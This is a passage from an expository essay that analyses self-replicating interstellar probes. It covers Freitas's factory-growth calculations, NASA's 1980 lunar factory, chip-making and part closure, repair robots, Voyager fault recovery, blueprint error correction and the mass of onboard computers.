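where M₀ is the seed's 443 tonnes.

Freitas found X by working back from the finished factory, which has to make 560,000 tonnes of unfuelled probe in 500 years. By his figures, a kilogram of probe takes 4.1 times as much rock as a kilogram of factory, so the same factory could make 4.1 times as much if it made machinery instead. Let x be the value of Xt after 500 years, and F the mass of the finished factory in tonnes. Then

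x = 4.1 × 560,000 ÷ F and F = 443eˣ.

Combining the two gives xeˣ ≈ 5,190. The solution is x ≈ 6.66, which makes F about 346,000 tonnes.

The seed therefore grows about 780-fold in 500 years, at 1.33 per cent a year, and doubles every 52 years. Freitas and Merkle later gave a doubling time of 53.7 years, which results from rounding the rate to 1.3 per cent. They also gave the unfuelled probe's mass as 107,000 tonnes, but in the 1980 paper that is the fuelled mass of the ship's braking section.

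If the seed started building the probe immediately, its output would never increase. In its first year it could make 5.9 tonnes of machinery or 1.4 tonnes of probe, and at that rate the probe would take 390,000 years. The table shows the times for other schedules, calculated with the same equation.

| Years of growth | Factory (tonnes) | Years to build one probe | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 443 | 390,000 | 390,000 |
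| 250 | 12,400 | 13,900 | 14,200 |
| 500 | 346,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 642 | 2.3 million | 75 | 717 |
| 1,000 | 270 million | 0.6 | 1,001 |

The fastest way to produce a first probe is to grow the factory for 642 years and then build the probe for 75. A sender who wanted many probes would let the factory grow longer. After 1,000 years of growth it could launch about three probes every two years, and after 1,500 it could use up the whole moon in 33 years.

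The refineries limit how fast the factory can grow. A kilogram of refinery can process about two tonnes of rock a year, but building a kilogram of factory takes 27 tonnes, mostly because of the lead requirement that Freitas copied from American industry. Without the lead, the refineries could support the same growth in about 80 years, but other machines, most likely the ones that make computer chips, would then limit it.

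### What Freitas asks of the computers

The computers coordinate production, schedules, repairs and inspections for 1,000 years. They also supervise the survey satellites, send reports home and respond to emergencies. Freitas intended the verifiers partly to guard against the computers' own mistakes.

He does not name any job in the factory that takes the "lateral thinking and intuition" he expected of the Daedalus computers.

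Such a job did not affect the size of the computers either. Freitas set their mass at 2.2 per cent of the mass they served, the same Daedalus ratio he used for the seed's computers. That gives 7,610 tonnes. The web copy of his paper misprints this figure as 76 kilograms in the text and 76,100 tonnes in the table. Only 7,610 tonnes fits both his total for the factory's machinery and his figure of 761 kilowatts for the computers' power supply.

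Some of the intelligence in the design is in the robots rather than the central computers. Freitas estimated how many fabricators he needed by assuming that a one-tonne "semi-intelligent" robot could match the output of a worker in heavy industry, 50 tonnes a year. At that rate, the finished factory needs only about 22 robots to make all the bulk parts of a starship. But a worker on Earth can produce 50 tonnes a year only because other people design the parts, set up the machines and deal with failures. The robots would have to do that work too, or the blueprint would have to make it unnecessary.

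### NASA's factory on the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a second design, which a NASA study team worked out in the summer of 1980. Its seed has a mass of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. The seed unpacks itself in a year and then makes its own mass in new machinery every year, so it grows about 75 times as fast as the interstellar probe's seed.

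Five robots pave the ground by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight, and others dig a circular pit around the site. Two sets of machines refine the soil, make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The factory starts as a disc 120 metres across and grows outwards. The team's estimates for the separate machines total 63 to 146 tonnes, so 100 tonnes is plausible but not precise.

The team calculated growth in two ways. If each factory works only on its own copy, the number doubles every year after the first, and there are 512 after ten years. If all the factories work together on the next one, N of them can finish it in 1/N years. The time to reach N factories is then

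T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years,

and after ten years there are 12,367. Working separately, they would need 14.6 years to reach that number. The difference comes entirely from coordination, since the machines are the same in both cases.

The central computer has a mass of 2.2 tonnes, or 2.2 per cent of the seed. The team estimated that running the seed takes about 16 billion bits of processing capacity and that describing it takes 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. They thought this was possible with the computers of 1980 or ones they could foresee. The estimate covers the known machines and their normal work, but not what it would take to deal with something unexpected.

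Freitas and Gilbreath state that designers cannot foresee every disturbance, so the factory needs goals and some ability to solve problems for itself. The study relies on future software for that ability and does not specify how it would work, but it also offers ways to use people instead. Workers on Earth could operate the machines by remote control or supervise a computer that handles routine work, or people could live in the factory. Light delay rules out remote control for a factory at another star.

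A companion chapter, NASA's *Space Exploration*, sets higher requirements for a machine that explores other planetary systems by itself. To understand new worlds, it would have to form and test hypotheses, and according to the chapter, the intelligence required "far outstrips the state of the art". A factory has a known product to make, so it needs to form and test hypotheses only when the known way of making that product fails.

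The lunar team also proposed four steps towards a working factory. First, a robot would build a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would build another to prove that it could. Second, the robot would also assemble other products. Third, it would receive only metal bars and sheets and have to make the parts itself. Fourth, it would receive only soil. The team expected each of the last two steps to be much harder than those before it, because every part the robot no longer receives requires another machine, which the factory must also be able to copy.

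### Why the last few per cent are hard

A simple sum shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose a design begins with 1,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind calls for r further kinds, on average, that are not yet on the list. Each of those calls for r more, and so on. The full list then has

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − r)

kinds of part. That is 2,000 if r is 0.5, 10,000 if r is 0.9, and 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers therefore try to make new machines from parts already on the list.

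Freitas and Gilbreath describe an argument that the list must end, because existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and it takes fewer kinds of machine than that to make them all. Human industry makes all its own machines, so full closure is possible. But industry has the whole Earth to work with, and Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines can be.

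Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The rest were "vitamin parts" such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. The lunar team found a similar pattern for raw materials. For each kilogram of product, a factory could get more than 90 per cent of the materials it needed from 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil. To get all of them, it would need 45 kilograms of soil if its machines contained only 18 elements, and nearly three tonnes if they contained the 84 that Freitas had counted for his probe.

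Microchips are probably the hardest of the vitamin parts. The factory has to grow an almost perfect silicon crystal, slice and polish it, and then repeatedly add, pattern and remove layers of material. An advanced chip goes through 500 or more steps, and errors accumulate. If each of 500 steps works 99.9 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of the chips come out right, but if each works 99 per cent of the time, fewer than 1 per cent do.

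Each step also needs equipment. The most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns weigh about 180 tonnes each, more than NASA's whole seed, and have more than 100,000 parts. The machines themselves contain chips, as well as lasers and mirrors from other specialised factories.

A probe could make do with simpler chips. The first commercial microprocessor, which Intel released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its smallest features were about a thousand times larger than those of the latest chips. Sam Zeloof, a student in the United States, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a home workshop in 2021. But he used second-hand equipment and bought his silicon wafers and chemicals, so he relied on vitamin parts too.

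Ellery suggests going back further, to vacuum tubes, which a factory could make from glass and a few metals. They would be much easier to produce but would take up far more room. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed 27 tonnes, yet it could do far less than a pocket calculator. A tube computer might be enough to control a furnace or a digger, but one that could design new processes would be enormous.

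The intelligence a probe needs therefore affects how hard the probe is to copy. If stored procedures are enough, the factory can use crude electronics and doesn't have to reproduce most of the chip industry. If every site needs something like an engineer's mind, each factory has to build the hardware to run it, or the probe has to bring that hardware.

Freitas found that making chips was a problem in his own design. The seed has to make 7,610 tonnes of computers for the factory and about 3,400 tonnes of spares. At the output he assumed for chip-making robots, the seed would need 709 tonnes of them from the start, 1.6 times its own total mass, and another 709 tonnes of robots to assemble the chips into circuits.

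His solution is to have half of the fabricators, about 41 tonnes, spend the first 267 years making only copies of themselves, until they total about 1,400 tonnes. The robots then rebuild them as chip-makers, and they produce nearly all of the computers in the remaining 233 years. The other half makes chips from the beginning, just fast enough to supply the growing factory until the first half is rebuilt. This is why the seed has three times as much fabricating machinery as the finished factory.

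The plan's arithmetic works, but it assumes that chip-making machines and ordinary machine tools consist of much the same modules. Those modules would have to include parts such as precise optics and vacuum pumps, which metal-cutting machines do not need. Freitas and Merkle describe the 1980 paper as the first published worked example of closure in materials. The paper shows that the moon contains the right elements, but it largely assumes closure in parts.

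### Carrying the chips

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein avoid the problem by designing a probe that makes no chips. It weighs less than 100 kilograms, not counting the parts it stores for its copies. It collects material from asteroids with a robotic arm, 3D-prints metal parts, and assembles them with the same arm. It can replicate about 70 per cent of its equipment.

| Made from asteroid material | Brought from Earth |
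|---|---|
| Structures, supports and brackets | Computers, chips, sensors and radios |
| Antennas and connectors | Solar cells |
| Mechanical parts of the printer, mining tools and thrusters | Wiring and other electrical parts |
| | Lasers and optics, in versions that use them |

The remaining 30 per cent has a large effect on cost. Borgue and Hein compare the cost of launching one replicating probe and its stored parts with that of launching the same number of ordinary probes. Their design becomes cheaper only after about 17 copies at 70 per cent replication, seven at 75 per cent and four at 90 per cent. These figures imply that an ordinary probe weighs somewhat more than a third as much as the replicating one. At 70 per cent, the stored parts for each copy therefore weigh nearly as much as an ordinary probe, so each copy saves little.

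The design is limited to the solar system because it relies on sunlight and some human control from Earth. The study lists AI as one of the main obstacles to anything larger, and suggests that landing and navigating without help would take something like artificial general intelligence. That is too pessimistic, since OSIRIS-REx and DART managed brief versions of both with software built only for those tasks. The doubts it raises about whether AI could run a complete mining and manufacturing complex are harder to dismiss.

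Stored chips also limit how many probes can be built. A probe that leaves with 1,000 sets of electronics can have at most 1,000 descendants across all generations. To supply one probe for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars, the first probe would have to carry 250,000 tonnes of electronics, even if each set weighed one gram.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a civilisation could spread between the stars without full replication, using spare modules, local repair and scavenged material. He imagines about 10,000 probes of ten kilograms each, whose descendants eventually number between a million and a billion. If none of them could make chips, each original probe would have to carry between 100 and 100,000 sets of chips for its descendants. Carrying 100 sets is feasible with very light electronics. Carrying 100,000 would limit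 each set to a tenth of a gram, even if the probe carried nothing else. So partial replication could cover a neighbourhood of stars, but a maximizer spreading across the whole galaxy would need factories that make their own computers.

### Factories without people

Some factories on Earth already run for long periods with nobody on the floor. FANUC has used robots to build other robots at a plant in Japan since 2001, and the plant can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. In 2024, the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a highly automated factory in Beijing that can make ten million phones a year. Both plants receive chips and other components from outside, so they correspond to the first two of NASA's four steps.

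These factories work because engineers have removed most of the variation. Parts arrive in known positions, and each machine does one job. General-purpose robots are meant to cope with less orderly surroundings, and they made progress in 2025. In April, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen in training, though it did not always succeed.

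In November 2025, the robot maker Figure reported on a trial of about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in over 1,250 hours. The forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot, and Figure's human engineers had to redesign it for the next model.

Larger deployments are still in preparation. In January 2026, Hyundai announced that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in Georgia from 2028. Hyundai plans for the robots to start by putting parts in order for assembly, and to be assembling components by 2030.

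Manufacturing in space is further behind. Ivliev describes current work as an early precursor of an industry that could extend itself. He also reports that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a huge chip factory in Texas in March 2026, mainly to supply computers in orbit. The long-range plan includes making solar panels and radiators on the Moon, but the chips would still come from Earth, as in Borgue and Hein's probe.

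### Coordination and invention

Coordinating a large factory takes a lot of computing. A scheduling test problem from 1963 has only ten jobs, which must each pass through ten machines. There are about 4 × 10⁶⁵ ways to order the jobs on the machines, and nobody proved which schedule was best until 1989. Freitas's factory would have thousands of machines, which would break down unpredictably.

But a factory only needs a workable schedule, not the best one. Simple rules, such as starting with the part that another machine needs soonest, usually produce one, and software can revise it whenever something changes. Chip plants on Earth already schedule thousands of batches of wafers at once this way. Such scheduling is *adaptive control*, however large the computer has to be, because the designers know in advance what the machines do and what counts as a good result. Inspecting parts against stored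 limits is also adaptive control, as is responding to emergencies that designers can list, such as a fire or a loss of power.

Coordination mistakes mostly cause delays. If poor scheduling slowed the growth of Freitas's seed by a tenth, the factory would reach full size after about 555 years instead of 500. A sender could accept that delay or add a bigger computer.

Invention is different because extra time may not help. Suppose a chip line that has worked for a century begins to produce faulty chips, and every stored test comes back normal. Engineers on Earth would compare good and bad chips, guess at causes, and try changes on a few wafers. They might find that a new seal was giving off traces of vapour, and design a different one. A machine that could do this would be capable of *on-site design*. A factory without that ability would eventually run out of working computers, however well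 it scheduled everything else.

It is hard to estimate how often this would happen. Factories on Earth need engineers constantly, but much of their work is introducing new products, which a replicating factory could avoid by making the same things for 1,000 years. It would also have the solutions to every problem its designers had met. But it would have to run every stage of production from ore to chips, and no one has yet done that without people for even a year.

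The senders could find many of the problems in advance by testing the factory nearby. Freitas proposed landing a seed on a moon in our own solar system, where people could correct the design and would also get a starship. The test would take about 1,000 years at his pace, or much less with a faster factory. The senders could then add each solution to the blueprint. But a single moon would test the factory on only one kind of rock, so it would not reveal faults that a different ore might cause.

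## Repairing machines and protecting the blueprint

Even if the senders test a factory thoroughly near home, parts of it will wear, crack and clog during 1,000 years of work at another star, and machines on site will have to repair them. Repair may well need more intelligence than any other job. A refinery does much the same thing every day, but a repair robot deals only with departures from the plan, and one fault often complicates the next.

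### The Daedalus repair robots

Nobody could have serviced Daedalus, the starship on which Freitas based his probe, during its 50-year flight. T. J. Grant, who wrote the study's 1978 papers on repair and computers, wanted 99.99 per cent of the components to survive the flight. Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013) compares this target with an Apollo mission that had only two defects, a survival rate of 99.9999 per cent, which implies about two million components. If a starship with that many components only just met Grant's target, about 200 would be broken on arrival.

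Grant calculated that replacing every broken part would take up to 739 tonnes of spares, on a ship with a payload of 450 tonnes. Repairing and reusing the parts would cut this to about 20 tonnes. The ship would therefore carry two *wardens*, mobile repair robots of about five tonnes each. Grant recommended giving them full autonomy, although the main computer could overrule them.

The wardens would need considerable skill to achieve this saving. Grant expected them to reach components that had never failed before, diagnose rare defects and devise new repair procedures. He warned that "simple failures are rare", and even a part that often broke could break in an unusual way.

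His best example is a crack in a structural member. A warden welds a plate over the crack, which restores the member's strength but narrows the gap between it and its neighbours. The warden can then no longer reach some unreliable units behind the member. The computer has to predict this before the welding starts. It can find another way to reach the units, mend the crack differently, or combine the two.

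Today's planning software could handle this example by adding the plate to a three-dimensional model of the ship, checking whether a warden could still reach each unit, and trying the other repairs on its list. That would be *adaptive control*. If none of the listed repairs worked, the computer would have to invent one, which is *on-site design*.

Designers cannot easily list every combination of failures in advance. Procedures for 10,000 separate failures would still leave about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Most of these don't interact, but designers have to work out which ones do. Storing all the answers in the blueprint would add almost no weight; the hard part is finding and testing them. Also, after a century of welds and bypasses, a machine no longer matches its description, and procedures written for the original may not fit it.

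### From two robots to 7,700

Freitas worked out how many wardens his factory needed by scaling up from Daedalus. Two wardens were to look after 901 tonnes of ship for 50 years. The factory's mass is 384 times as great and it runs for ten times as long, so it needs

2 × 384 × 10 ≈ 7,700 wardens.

The factor of ten is doubtful. A robot that can look after 450 tonnes this year can do so again next year, so about 770 would be enough at any one time unless old machines fail much more often. A total of 7,700 makes sense if each warden wears out after 50 years, but Freitas's power budget has them all working at once. Scaling by mass is also crude, because a refinery full of hot acid probably needs more attention per tonne than a coasting starship.

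The same scaling by mass gives 238 wardens for the flight. Freitas cuts this to ten by accepting 99.9 per cent reliability, because the flight is a small part of the cycle.

Thousands of repair robots could share one diagnostic program and one record of past faults instead of each having a separate mind, so a solution found by one would reach the others at once. A large factory also provides more repair experience than a single ship. If a defect appears once in 1,000 years on any one machine, it will appear about eight times a year among 7,700 identical machines.

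### Making new parts instead of mending old ones

Daedalus needed skilled repairers because it had to carry every spare from home, whereas a factory can make its own. The table compares the spares a factory would use each year with the new machinery it could make, both as a share of the factory's mass. The first two rows apply Grant's figures to Daedalus's 450-tonne payload, as Freitas did for the first row.

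| Spares used or machinery made | Share of factory mass per year |
|---|---|
| Spares, if robots mend broken parts | 0.09% |
| Spares, if robots only replace them | 3.3% |
| New machinery from Freitas's growing factory | 1.3% |
| New machinery from NASA's 1980 lunar design | 100% |

Without repair, Freitas's factory would wear out two and a half times as fast as it could rebuild itself, while NASA's design would use only about 3 per cent of its output on replacements. These rates are rough and come from a ship's components, but the gap between the two factories is large. A fast factory can melt down a failed motor and make another without diagnosing the fault. The scrap is much richer than ore because it already contains the rare elements.

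Freitas treats his short-lived fuel-collecting balloons this way, and he also considers replacing the factory. He thinks error correction and inspection might extend its life from 1,000 to perhaps 5,000 years, long enough to build nine probes. Once the factory's defects became fatal, the last working probe could land at the site and use the ruins as raw material.

Replacing whole modules is a compromise between mending a part and scrapping a machine. Suppose that one of a machine's 100 modules is faulty. A robot can find which half contains the fault by swapping one half for good modules and checking whether the machine works. Repeating this on the faulty half finds the module in at most seven rounds, and the robot doesn't need to know what caused the fault. The method fails if the fault comes and goes, or if it lies in the wiring and burns out each new module.

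Backups can keep the work going while a failed machine is replaced, without anyone having to find out why it failed. Suppose an acid pump runs for a year on average before it fails, and the factory takes a week to replace it. A refinery with one pump will be without acid for about seven days a year. If either of two pumps can do the whole job, both will be out for about three hours a year. With three such pumps, all three will be out for about three and a half minutes a year.

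### Faults that every copy shares

The pump calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If an impurity in the acid eats through the seals, all three pumps will stop at about the same time, and a replacement built from the same blueprint will have the same seals.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way in June 1996. It carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one as a backup. Both ran Ariane 4 software that could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The backup shut down first, and the main unit followed within a tenth of a second. The rocket swerved, broke up and destroyed itself.

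Even if a fault of this kind affects each machine design only once in 1,000 years, a factory with 1,000 designs will have about one a year. Designers can foresee many of these faults and store the fixes, but extra copies will not help with the rest.

Using two different designs for the same job gives some protection, but each new design adds parts that the factory has to make. Separate designers also make similar mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

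Age could be another shared fault, because spares made of the same alloy would age in storage alongside the parts they were meant to replace. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) questions whether any material could survive 10,000 years or more of transit. This is a serious worry for Tipler's 60,000-year flight to Barnard's Star, but much less of one for Freitas's 51-year flight.

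### How people rescued Voyager 1

Engineers have kept the two Voyagers running since 1977 without being able to touch them, so the missions show how much thought remote diagnosis takes. By the time Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989, the project had taken about 11,000 years of human work, including design and construction. It still costs $5–7 million a year (Foust 2026, *Light-day journey*). Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates the spacecraft, told Foust that for any type of failure he could name, the team had "worked through that failure mode in 20 different ways".

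The spacecraft can protect themselves to some extent. In October 2026 Voyager 1's signal disappeared and came back about two days later. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), one group of thrusters had gone offline and their backups had switched on automatically. The program that does this, called *fault protection*, then puts the spacecraft into a stable state while people look for the cause. When the same kind of program switched off a transmitter in 2024, NASA expected the diagnosis to take days to weeks.

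A harder problem began on 14 November 2023, when Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) and a technical account by EEJournal describe how engineers solved it. The table compares their steps with what an on-board system would have needed.

| What the engineers did | What an on-board system would have needed |
|---|---|
| Noticed that the data had become unreadable, although the spacecraft still received commands | A check on its own messages before sending them |
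| Decided that the likely culprit was the computer that packages the data, and not the unit that passes them to the transmitter | A model of how the two units work together, and a way to test each |
| Sent a "poke" on 1 March 2024 to make the computer jump to another point in its program | A list of safe experiments, or the ability to devise one |
| Saw on 3 March that part of the garbled signal had changed, and decoded it as a readout of the computer's memory | Direct access to that memory |
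| Found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt, because of one failed chip | A good copy for comparison |
| Divided the lost code into pieces that fitted into free memory elsewhere, and corrected every reference to its old location | Spare memory and a program for moving code |
| Sent the first pieces on 18 April and learned on 20 April that they worked | A way to test a change and reverse it |

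Engineers could have built almost everything in the right-hand column in advance. Ordinary computers already check their memory for errors, and standard software can move code and correct the references to it. With the right preparation, adaptive control could have carried out the whole rescue, probably in minutes. The engineers took five months partly because they could see so little of the computer and had to wait 45 hours for each test result. Nobody in the 1970s had prepared for this failure, and Voyager's computers had little room for such preparations because they have only about 70 kilobytes of memory between them.

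When Voyager 1 stopped sending data again in November 2026, the project manager told Foust that the team had seen this kind of problem before, so the engineers had a place to start looking. A factory could gain the same advantage by adding each solved failure to its stored procedures.

Another rescue would have been harder to automate. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause*, the spacecraft's main roll thrusters stopped working in 2004 after two small heaters lost power. Engineers judged the heaters unfixable and relied on the backups. About twenty years later the backups were clogging, so the team reconsidered. They guessed that a disturbance had flipped a switch in the heaters' power circuit, and in 2025 they got the old thrusters working again. A program that had marked the thrusters as dead would not have tried this unless it could reopen an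 old diagnosis and consider a different cause.

Engineers also protected Voyager 1 by testing a change on Voyager 2 first. In 2026 they wanted to save power by swapping three devices, all at the same moment, for three that used less, without letting the spacecraft get too cold. They started with Voyager 2 because it had more power to spare and was closer to Earth, and repeated the swap on Voyager 1 about six weeks later. A factory full of identical machines could test nearly every new repair this way, on a machine it could do without.

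### Six copies of the blueprint

Stored data are much easier to repair than machines, because a computer can compare copies exactly. Freitas's seed carries six memory stores, each with the complete blueprint. Three stay near the factory. To retrieve information, the factory reads two of these at random and checks the third if they differ. Robots bury the other three in separate rock vaults on the far side of the moon, where an accident at the factory cannot damage them. Before a new probe leaves, the factory compares at least three of the original stores and writes the result into six blank ones.

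Freitas calls the chance of damage at the same position in two stores "exceedingly small" but does not calculate it. Let p be the chance that a given bit has changed by the time of copying. A majority vote among three stores fails at a position if two of them are wrong there, which happens with a probability of about 3p². With 9.06 × 10¹² bits in the blueprint, the expected number of wrong bits after the vote is

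3p² × 9.06 × 10¹².

Comparing all six stores is safer, because even a tie requires three of them to be wrong at the same position. There are 20 ways to choose those three, so the expected number of ties is 20p³ × 9.06 × 10¹².

| Chance that a bit has changed | Damaged bits in each store | Wrong bits after a vote of three | Ties in a vote of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 9,060 | 0.00003 | 0.0000000000002 |
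| One in a million | 9 million | 27 | 0.0002 |
| One in 10,000 | 906 million | 270,000 | 180 |

In the first row, three stores are ample, because the factory would pass on a wrong bit about once in 37,000 copies. In the second row, each new blueprint would contain about 27 errors with three stores, but almost certainly none with six.

The factory could also compare the stores more often, so that damage has less time to accumulate. If it checked and corrected three stores every year for 1,000 years, the 27 errors in the second row would fall to 0.027. Correcting the stores would require rewritable memory, but Freitas's are read-only.

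Error-correcting codes achieve the same protection with less memory. They add check bits, calculated from the data, so that a computer can work out which bits have changed. A simple code invented in the 1940s adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven. Storing three full copies of those four bits would take eight extra bits. Voyager 2 protected its pictures of Uranus and Neptune with a more powerful code.

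All of this takes only a *fixed program*. The computer can repair the blueprint without understanding it, just as von Neumann's copier duplicated its tape without understanding it. But without that understanding, the computer can't catch mistakes in the original design. Voting preserves them because all six stores contain the same error, such as the pump's bad seal.

### Errors in the machines themselves

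Machines that cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy can make flawed copies even from a perfect blueprint. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that these flaws would accumulate until the probes could no longer reproduce, even "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. He offers this as a reason why no alien probes have reached us.

His argument comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so faulty ribosomes can build even worse ones. Biologists who modelled this found that below a critical level of accuracy, each generation is worse than the last until the process collapses. Above that level, the error rate settles at a stable value, as it normally does in living cells.

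Kowald illustrates the first outcome with a simple model. A probe of generation n works at a fraction S(n) = qⁿ of full quality, and the time it takes to reproduce is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − 0.1),

so reproduction stops when quality falls to 10 per cent. He sets q at 0.95, which means a 5 per cent loss with each copy, and chooses k so that the first copy takes 500 years. The line ends after 45 generations. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but take another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

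In this model, crossing the Galaxy in five-light-year steps would take 20,000 generations, so the loss per copy could be no more than about 0.01 per cent. If probes were launched directly at distant targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, there would be only two or three generations, and a line losing 5 per cent per copy would keep at least 86 per cent of its original quality. But losses would also build up within each factory, because its machines build other machines. Freitas's seed doubles nearly ten times as it grows, and a 5 per cent loss at each doubling would leave the finished factory at about 61 per cent of the seed's quality.

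The model leaves out the second outcome, in which quality settles. A different equation allows for both. Suppose a machine whose parts are off by an average distance d makes parts that are off by ad + e, where a is the share of the error that it passes on and e is the new error it adds. If e is one micrometre and a is 0.5, the error settles at two micrometres. If a is 1.05, the error reaches 160 micrometres after 45 generations and keeps growing. The line therefore survives if its machines can make parts more accurate than their own.

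Ellery gives two replies to Kowald. The first is to protect the blueprint with several layers of error-correcting code and to limit the number of generations. This prevents mutations in the data, but the errors Kowald describes do not come from the data. The second reply, that each generation can keep its manufacturing accurate by precise measurement and calibration, answers him more directly.

Each generation can check its tools against physical references instead of against its parents' tools. Machinists can make a flat surface without copying one by grinding three metal plates against each other in alternating pairs. Two plates can match if one is hollow and the other bulges, but all three can match each other only if they are flat. For lengths, a factory can use the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star. The inspection robots reject any part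 outside the limits, and none of this requires more than adaptive control.

Kowald accepts that an error-proof probe is possible and argues only that nobody would want to build it. He thinks mortal senders would want results from nearby stars within their lifetimes and would give up some accuracy for faster copying. He sketches this trade-off as a curve but has no data to show that the fastest design would fall below the critical accuracy. The argument also depends on the senders' impatience, so it would not apply to a paperclip maximizer with no natural lifespan.

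Ellery's generation limit, named after the Hayflick limit on how many times ordinary human cells can divide, could end a faulty line of probes before it spread too far. Each probe would need only a counter, which takes no intelligence. But the limit would also end healthy lines, so a sender who wanted to cross the Galaxy in short hops would have to set it in the thousands of generations.

### The grade that each strategy demands

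How clever a repair system has to be depends on how much the factory can afford to throw away.

| Strategy | What the system must do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the blueprint | Compare copies or apply a code | Fixed program |
| Limit the number of generations | Count | Fixed program |
| Switch to a backup | Notice that a machine has stopped | Fixed program |
| Replace modules | Run tests in order and swap what fails | Adaptive control |
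| Scrap and rebuild | Recognise poor output and remake the machine | Adaptive control |
| Keep tools accurate | Measure them and adjust them | Adaptive control |
| Mend unfamiliar damage, as on Daedalus | Invent a repair and foresee its side effects | On-site design |
| Cure an unforeseen fault in every copy | Find the cause, change the design and test it | On-site design, or general intelligence if the cause is new to science |

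A sender can avoid the second-to-last row of the table, but not the last, by building a fast, modular factory with plenty of spares. If a factory has one shared fault a year and its designers have foreseen 99 in every 100, it will have an unforeseen one about once a century. Freitas's factory would have about ten in its 1,000 years, and would need either a designer on site or years of waiting for instructions by radio. If a factory finished its work in ten years, an unforeseen fault would occur at only about one site in ten, and a sender with many targets might accept that loss. The shorter schedule helps with faults that come with age, such as slow corrosion, but not with early ones, such as an impurity in the local rock that ruins every pump in the first week.

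## The mass and energy of an onboard mind

A designer on site needs a computer to run on, which the senders have to accelerate and then stop at the destination. Published estimates of its mass vary widely. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 30 grams for a complete replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Andreas Hein estimates 260 tonnes for a probe with the computing power of one human brain. That is almost nine million times as much, and Hein's figure includes no separate allowance for mining or manufacturing equipment.

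### Where the 30 grams comes from

Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator's mass between 30 grams and 500 tonnes. The upper figure is roughly the mass of Freitas's seed, which they treat as a reasonable maximum because they consider his design extremely conservative.

For the lower figure, they first considered Freitas and Merkle's molecular assembler, which would build things atom by atom and weigh about a hundredth as much as a bacterium. They set it aside because nobody knows how to make one. Instead, they assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and allowed 30 times the mass of the smallest acorn.

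They estimate that the data for the AI and the blueprint would weigh no more than a few grams. But they don't estimate how many calculations the AI would perform, what hardware would perform them, or how much power it would use. The comparison with an acorn can't help estimate these, because an acorn has no brain.

Their rule gives a different answer when applied to brains. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, nearly 50 times as much as their whole replicator. A cat's brain weighs about 30 grams, which would leave no mass for the arms. The only general intelligence we know of is much too heavy for this probe, though engineers may well build a lighter one than evolution did.

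Sandberg told Muehlhauser in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* that a replicator might need only a lower order of intelligence, since many animals build elaborate structures and find their way through complex surroundings without much general intelligence. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons in 0.04 cubic millimetres, yet the fly can avoid collisions in flight, learn from experience and remember the outcome of past fights. *Adaptive control* therefore fits easily into 30 grams, but it is unclear whether the two higher grades would.

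### What an extra kilogram costs

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes use rockets only for braking. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, the mass it needs at the start of braking is

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)],

where m₁ is the mass of the replicator, v is the speed it has to lose and c is the speed of light. They put u at 56.7 per cent of light speed for an antimatter rocket, 8.43 per cent for fusion and 3.97 per cent for fission. To stop a fusion probe from 80 per cent of light speed, the exponent is 1.099 ÷ 0.0843, or about 13, and the mass ratio is about 450,000. Every extra kilogram of computer therefore adds about 450 tonnes to the probe.

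The next table gives the launch mass for each kilogram that arrives. The first row applies the same equation to a speed close to that of Freitas's probe, and the others follow from Armstrong and Sandberg's results.

| Speed at launch | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.2 kg | 3.3 kg | 13 kg |
| 50% | 2.6 kg | 670 kg | 1,000 tonnes |
| 80% | 6.9 kg | 450 tonnes | 1 billion tonnes |
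| 99% | 107 kg | 43 billion tonnes | 10²⁶ tonnes |

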